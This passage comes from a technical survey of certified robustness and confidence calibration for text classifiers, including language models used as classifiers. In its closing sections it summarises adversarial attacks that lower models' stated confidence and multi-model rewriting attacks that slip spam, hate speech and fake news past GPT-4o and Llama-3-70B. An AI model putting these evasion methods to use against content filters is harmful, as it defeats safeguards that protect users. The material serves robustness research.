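For substitutions, the reasoning is short:

1. The strings x and x′ differ in at most r positions.
2. Random deletion removes all the differing elements with probability at least βʳ. What remains of x and of x′ then has the same distribution, so the votes do too.
3. Some differing element survives in at most 1 − βʳ of the copies. Even if all of those copies voted for y before the change and none did afterwards, the vote share would fall by no more than 1 − βʳ.

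Insertions and deletions never give a worse limit than substitutions, so a method that only deletes can protect against all three kinds of edit.

The label can't change while v(x′) stays above one half. With β = 0.9 and v(x) = 0.98, the vote share is at least 0.51 after six edits, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.46 after seven. Even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the label after seven edits. Raising β to 0.99 allows up to 68 edits, but a 200-word review would shrink to two words on average, leaving the base classifier little text to work with. The method works best on long, redundant inputs, and the paper's main example is malware detection, where a file can have hundreds of thousands of bytes.

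Three different numbers in this method could be called "confidence":

- The vote share v(x) is the proportion of altered copies that receive a label.
- The statistical confidence, 1 − α, concerns the sampling. A program can't run the classifier on every possible copy, so it estimates v(x) from a sample.
- The model's own confidence is the probability that the base classifier gives to a class for one particular text.

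The vote share can differ widely from the base classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of only 0.55 on every copy, the vote share for "positive" is still 1.

The standard sampling procedure comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a paper on images. One small sample identifies the leading class, and a fresh sample gives a lower limit on its vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α. If all 4,000 copies in the fresh sample agree, the limit at 99.9% statistical confidence is 0.998. The procedure overstates the vote share in at most one run in 1,000. This error rate doesn't measure whether the label is correct. If the limit is too low to establish a winner, the system abstains.

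The τ in the definition applies to the model's own confidence, so a certificate about votes doesn't directly cover it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020) certified confidence for images in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They average the classifier's probabilities over the altered copies and compute a radius within which the average for a class stays above a chosen threshold.

The deletion argument can do the same for text, although *RS-Del* does not present this result. Step 3 only requires each copy to contribute a number between 0 and 1, so that number can be the base classifier's probability for y instead of a vote. If β = 0.9, no wrong class can reach the threshold while the average for y stays above 0.1. With an original average of 0.98, it stays above 0.1 for up to 20 edits, compared with six for the guarantee that the label does not change.

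Huang, Marchant and colleagues apply thresholds to the vote share, as an operator would. They made it harder for a file to count as harmless, which raised the median certified radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as many as 582 without reducing overall accuracy.

Later work adapts the method to language. Huang and colleagues developed CERT-ED for texts with more than two possible labels. It beat the masking method RanMASK on four of five datasets, in both accuracy and the number of strings covered. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths large language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones.

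*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. Above a minimum rate, it keeps about the same number of words from every text. If that number is 20, it deletes 90% of a 200-word text and 95% of a 400-word one. The proof is harder because x′ may differ from x in length, and therefore in deletion rate, so the program checks each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions separately. The paper tests the method with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on reviews, spam and unreliable news. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with fixed-rate deletion and masking, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most 2% lower.

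### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate covers the whole permitted set. The remaining share is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that an attacker can push to a wrong label. The separation property restricts this same quantity for confident errors.

In the newest result, Bouri and colleagues claim 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset when any word may change to a listed neighbour, about 23.4% better than limiting the first derivatives alone. The table gives earlier results, newest first.

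| Method | Data and classifier | Permitted changes | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant (2025) | AG News, one convolutional layer | 1 character edit | 74.8% | 38.8% |
| Lipschitz constant (2025) | AG News, one convolutional layer | 2 character edits | 74.8% | 13.9% |
| Lipschitz constant (2025) | SST, one convolutional layer | 1 character edit | 69.7% | 18.7% |
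| Lipschitz constant (2025) | Fake-news articles, one convolutional layer | 2 character edits | 98.0% | 75.3% |
| Random deletion (2023) | Malware, convolutional network MalConv | 128 byte edits | 96.5% | 91% |
| Interval bounds (2019) | IMDB, convolutional network | any word to a listed neighbour | 81% | 74.2% |
| Interval bounds (2019) | SNLI, summed word embeddings | any word to a listed neighbour | 79% | 72.7% |

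The permitted sets differ so much that the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The malware detector's limit of 128 bytes is much larger than a limit of two characters, but its median certified radius was only about 0.06% of the file. Within a single news dataset, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could certify long items more often than short ones, presumably because one character is a smaller part of a long text.

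Some of the low figures reflect weak proofs more than weak classifiers. On AG News, a complete check found that 62.1% of texts withstood every possible one-edit change, but the Lipschitz certificate proved this for only 38.8%. At two edits, the strongest attack left 46.5% correctly labelled, so the true share is between 13.9% and 46.5%.

Training for certificates lowers ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB. The loss was larger for the Lipschitz method on SST, where ordinary training reached 86% to 89% and the constrained networks stayed at or below 70%. Always guessing the more common class on SST would give 55.7%. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, which smooths by swapping in synonyms, gained some robustness but fell from 96% to 82% accuracy.

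The methods differ more in the size of model they can handle. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that a tokeniser would need its own Lipschitz constant. Smoothing only needs the base classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture, but it takes more computing time. AdaptDel runs the classifier 1,000 times to choose a label and another 4,000 times to certify it, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes one run.

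### What a certificate assumes about meaning

A certificate is a proof about a set of strings that are all assumed to have the same correct label, y. Huang, Marchant and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against one arbitrary word substitution must give both sentences the same label, so the proof guarantees an error.

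Adding a confidence threshold τ weakens the requirement, but it is still wrong. The classifier may label "He hates cat" negative, but only with a probability below τ. At τ = 0.9, a classifier could not be certified if it gave this plainly negative sentence a probability of 0.9 or more of being negative.

Lists of synonyms reduce the problem if the lists are accurate. Jia and colleagues built their lists from word embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart, and used a language model to remove implausible substitutes. They also fixed each list according to the original text and allowed only one substitution per position, because repeated substitutions drift from the original meaning. When they linked neighbours of neighbours throughout a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words formed a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a list for "great" wrongly included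 "terrible", a classifier's failure to distinguish the two words would be certified as robustness.

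## How far a text model's probability can be trusted

Two classifiers can give every text the same label and still differ in which texts pass a threshold of τ = 0.9. This is because the threshold applies to probabilities, and rescaling the logits changes the probabilities without changing the labels.

### Temperature and calibration

The temperature T is a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label doesn't change. A temperature below 1 moves the top probability towards 1, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. With two classes, the wrong class t reaches the confidence threshold τ when its logit exceeds that of y by at least T · ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

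Suppose an altered spam message gives "not spam" a margin of 1.0 over "spam":

| Temperature | Probability of "not spam" | Passes τ = 0.9 | Margin needed for τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | yes | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | no | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.56 | no | 8.79 |

The filter makes the same mistake in all three rows. A developer could eliminate every adversarial example at τ = 0.9 by raising T far enough, without correcting any labels.

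Calibration is a reason to prefer one temperature over another. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. If half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both, the error is 0.05. Temperature scaling reduces this error by choosing the T that minimises the average of −ln p_y on held-out texts with known labels.

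### Extreme confidence and apparent robustness

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues used temperature to make a classifier look robust. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short film reviews and made one version extremely confident and another extremely unsure. All versions gave the same labels, but standard attacks were much less successful against the very confident one. The last two rows of the table are for DDi-AT, a separately trained classifier.

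| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered text | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Very confident | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Very confident, attacked after calibration | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Very unsure | 89.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Very unsure, attacked after calibration | 89.0% | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
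| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT, attacked after calibration | 87.9% | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings that TextFooler and PWWS derive from the probabilities of the original model and its very confident version. The average correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature would not change TextFooler's ranking, because a smaller margin always means a smaller probability. Rounding is therefore the likely cause of the low correlation. The very unsure version had an average confidence of 50.00007%, and 32-bit arithmetic can represent only about a dozen values between 50% and that figure.

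DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, shows that this can happen by accident. It rescales every gradient to a fixed length before updating the network, which raised average confidence on unaltered reviews to 99.97%, compared with 96.98% without rescaling. Someone who looked only at accuracy under attack would have concluded that the method made the model much more robust.

To expose the illusion of robustness, an attacker applies temperature scaling to a copy of the classifier, searches for adversarial examples there, and tries them on the original. The examples still work because both versions give the same labels. Choosing the temperature by calibration removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the very confident version but little of the very unsure one's. For the unsure version, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy most,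 which brought accuracy under TextFooler down to 17.8%. They recommend temperature scaling in every test of robustness.

Their figures also show that a fixed τ can mean little. On texts altered by PWWS, the very confident version averaged 99.95% confidence, so at least 99.5% of those texts must have received their label, right or wrong, with a probability of 0.9 or more. The very unsure version averaged 50.00004%, so none of the roughly 1,000 texts could have reached 0.9. Calibrating the very confident version lowered its average to 75.9%, so at most 65% of the texts could have reached 0.9.

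Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, seems to give a real improvement. Training at T = 200 raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, even though the attacks ran on a calibrated copy. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by one percentage point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for the high temperature by pushing the logits of different classes further apart.

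### Making thresholds comparable

If a researcher calibrates each classifier before applying τ, a threshold of 0.9 means roughly the same thing for all of them on ordinary text, since labels at that confidence are right about nine times in ten. This doesn't hold on attacked text. The calibrated film-review classifier had an average confidence of 90.4% on unaltered reviews, close to its accuracy of 89.0%. Under PWWS its average confidence was still 75.9%, but its accuracy was about 20%. No temperature could bring the average confidence down to 20%, because the top class of two always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss but doesn't explicitly enforce calibration on altered inputs.

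A low calibration error can also come from an uninformative classifier. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. If a classifier is right 89% of the time and always reports 0.89, no altered text can pass τ = 0.9.

Another option is to set τ by a quantile, for example at the confidence that 80% of correctly labelled, unaltered texts reach. Stutz and colleagues chose their rejection threshold for images this way. With two classes, temperature doesn't affect which texts reach τ, because it never changes which of two texts has the higher confidence. With more classes, it can change that order. Suppose one text's top class leads a single close rival by 1.0, with a third class far behind. Another text's top class leads two rivals by 1.5 each. Their confidences are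 0.73 and 0.69 at T = 1, but 0.982 and 0.995 at T = 0.25. A quantile also sets τ relative to the classifier's usual confidence, so τ might be only 0.6 for a classifier that is unsure of everything.

Requiring a fixed margin between logits doesn't remove the effect of the temperature T, because T divides the margins too. Dividing zₜ − z_y by the classifier's median margin on correctly labelled texts cancels T for any number of classes and avoids the rounding of probabilities near 1. But the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the label is right, and computing it requires the logits or very precise probabilities.

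### Language models as classifiers

A BERT classifier has one output for each class. A general language model such as GPT-4o has one output for each token in its vocabulary, and researchers use it as a classifier by prompting it to reply with a label. The classifier is then the combination of the model, the prompt and the rule for reading the reply. Researchers can get a probability for a label from the probabilities of the label words, from the share of repeated replies that give that label, or by asking the model for a number.

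Suppose the prompt is "Is this message spam? Answer Yes or No." For an altered spam message, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.30 as the next token and "Yes" 0.02. The remaining 0.68 goes to other tokens, such as "The" and "This". The raw probability of "No" is below the confidence threshold τ = 0.9, but dividing it by the total for the two labels gives 0.94, which is above the threshold.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared raw and divided probabilities for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, with five prompt wordings each. Switching between the two changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with divided ones.

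The probability also depends on the label words. If the labels are "spam" and "legitimate" instead of "Yes" and "No", the researcher reads the probability from different tokens, and the model may assign more probability to one of them regardless of the message. Some probability may also go to variants such as lower-case "yes", and the researcher has to decide whether to include them.

Prompt wording can change the labels themselves. Across four wordings, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on film reviews varied by 8 percentage points and Mistral-7B's by 50. Some of this variation may come from how the label is extracted from the model's reply. On science questions, a prompt that asked for reasoning first seemed to cut accuracy by 72% to 88%, because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Reading the final answer instead recovered almost all of the loss. If an edit changed how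 the reply began, a program with this fault would count the text as an adversarial example even though the model had labelled it correctly.

### Repeated samples

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The share of replies that give a label can serve as that label's probability. These replies all come from the same unaltered prompt, unlike the votes in randomised smoothing.

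If the reply is a single label word, the sampling temperature changes the share of sampled replies that give a label just as it changes the label's probability. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the label it picks has a share of 1 for every text. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the share also reflects how much the reasoning varies.

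A threshold is unreliable when the probability is estimated from only a few samples. If a model gives a wrong label with probability 0.8, there is a 38% chance that the label will appear in at least nine of ten replies. An attack that tries ten such texts will almost certainly find one that seems to pass τ = 0.9, so the researcher has to test the final text again with fresh samples.

### Confidence stated in words

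Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so researchers ask the model how sure it is and read a number such as "90%" from the reply. The model generates this number as ordinary text, so the numbers for different labels need not sum to 1, as softmax probabilities do. A model might state 90% for "spam" and, when asked about the other label, 90% for "not spam". Even when the stated confidence for one label is above 0.5, another label could therefore get a higher number.

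Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with label probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten possible answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, label probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
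| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. On the easier datasets, neither source was consistently better. With one prompt wording, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on film reviews contained a readable confidence value.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which the confidence of commercial models, like that of these small ones, exceeded their accuracy on average. The commercial models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A fixed τ of 0.9 would therefore be too lenient on hard texts and too strict on easy ones.

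Asking a model for a confidence score can also affect its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models kept their answers when someone tried to persuade them otherwise. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5, models were easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. A researcher who adds such a request may be testing a slightly different classifier.

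### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to a prompt that lower the model's stated confidence. They adapted TextFooler to rank words by how far the stated confidence falls when each is removed. A simpler attack replaces, swaps or removes words at random and keeps the changes that lower the confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general, medical and legal questions, with four ways of asking for confidence.

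Even without an attack, the models' stated confidence depended heavily on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged about 94% when the prompt asked for an answer and a number, and about 69% when it asked the model to work in steps and rate each one. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 87% and 61%.

The adapted TextFooler lowered stated confidence by 5.8 percentage points on average and changed 22% of correct answers. The random attack lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42% of correct answers. On GPT-4o, the random attack lowered confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13% of correct answers. Removing or swapping words can change a question's meaning, so some of the changed answers may not be mistakes.

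Another attack adds a fixed string to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. An evolutionary search selects words that lower confidence across many questions. On Llama-3-8B, these strings lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points, while random words had almost no effect. But random words also changed 45% of the correct answers, and the selected strings changed 56%, so most of the changed answers may have little to do with the search. Obadinma and Zhu also report that common defences were mostly ineffective or made things worse.

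These attacks lower confidence, whereas an attack with a threshold needs a wrong answer given with high confidence. A test with AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts that other researchers had made without considering stated confidence, is more relevant to τ. These texts reduced the models' accuracy on film reviews, but average stated confidence fell by at most 5%. A model that usually states more than 90% would probably pass the threshold on many of its mistakes. Researchers could measure this properly by running Obadinma and Zhu's search in the opposite direction, keeping only texts that produce a wrong answer and raising the stated confidence.

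### Calibration under altered input

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave similar values when the prompt or the answer was reworded without changing its meaning. But they often failed to give different values to answers with different meanings.

A predictor can do well on a calibration test even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues assigned each question a difficulty and built a predictor that used only that difficulty. Its calibration error was 0.01, yet it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. This is a serious fault for a threshold on the wrong label, because a text would pass τ = 0.9 when the question looked easy, whichever answer the model gave.

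*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) improves calibration by adding distracting text to the prompt, measuring how much the prediction and its uncertainty change, and adjusting the original confidence accordingly. Across seven classification datasets and six language models, it reduced the average calibration error from 23% to 7%. Adversarial texts that only just change the label may well be unstable under distraction. If so, the method would lower their confidence, and fewer would pass the threshold τ. But an attacker who knew about the method could search for wrong answers that stay stable, so the results on ordinary text don't show how well it would work against an attack.

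### Services that return only a label

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their attacker sees only the target's label. In the stronger of their two methods, Dynamic Deceptor, one language model explains why the target chose the correct label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks that the new text is similar enough to the original. If the attack fails, the process repeats with feedback, up to eight times. The other method, Static Deceptor, leaves out the first two models and gives the rewriting model fixed instructions.

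| Dataset | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts. The new attacks make much larger changes, and their success rates depend on the similarity check. Sultana and colleagues found that in many of Static Deceptor's successes against Llama-3-70B on spam, the altered text kept only fragments of the original message, although the checking model had scored the two as very similar. A fragment may no longer be spam, so some of these successes may be invalid.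 Both target models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Nobody can tell how many of these texts would pass τ = 0.9. An attacker could estimate the probability by sending the same text many times and counting the labels, but this takes many more queries and works only if the service samples its replies at random. If the service always gives the same reply, nobody outside it can apply the threshold.

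A partial list of probabilities is sometimes enough to check the confidence threshold. Suppose a service returns only the five most probable tokens, with "No" at 0.60 and the fifth at 0.01. If "Yes" is not on the list, its probability is at most 0.01, so "No" has at least 98% of the total for the two labels and passes the threshold τ = 0.9.
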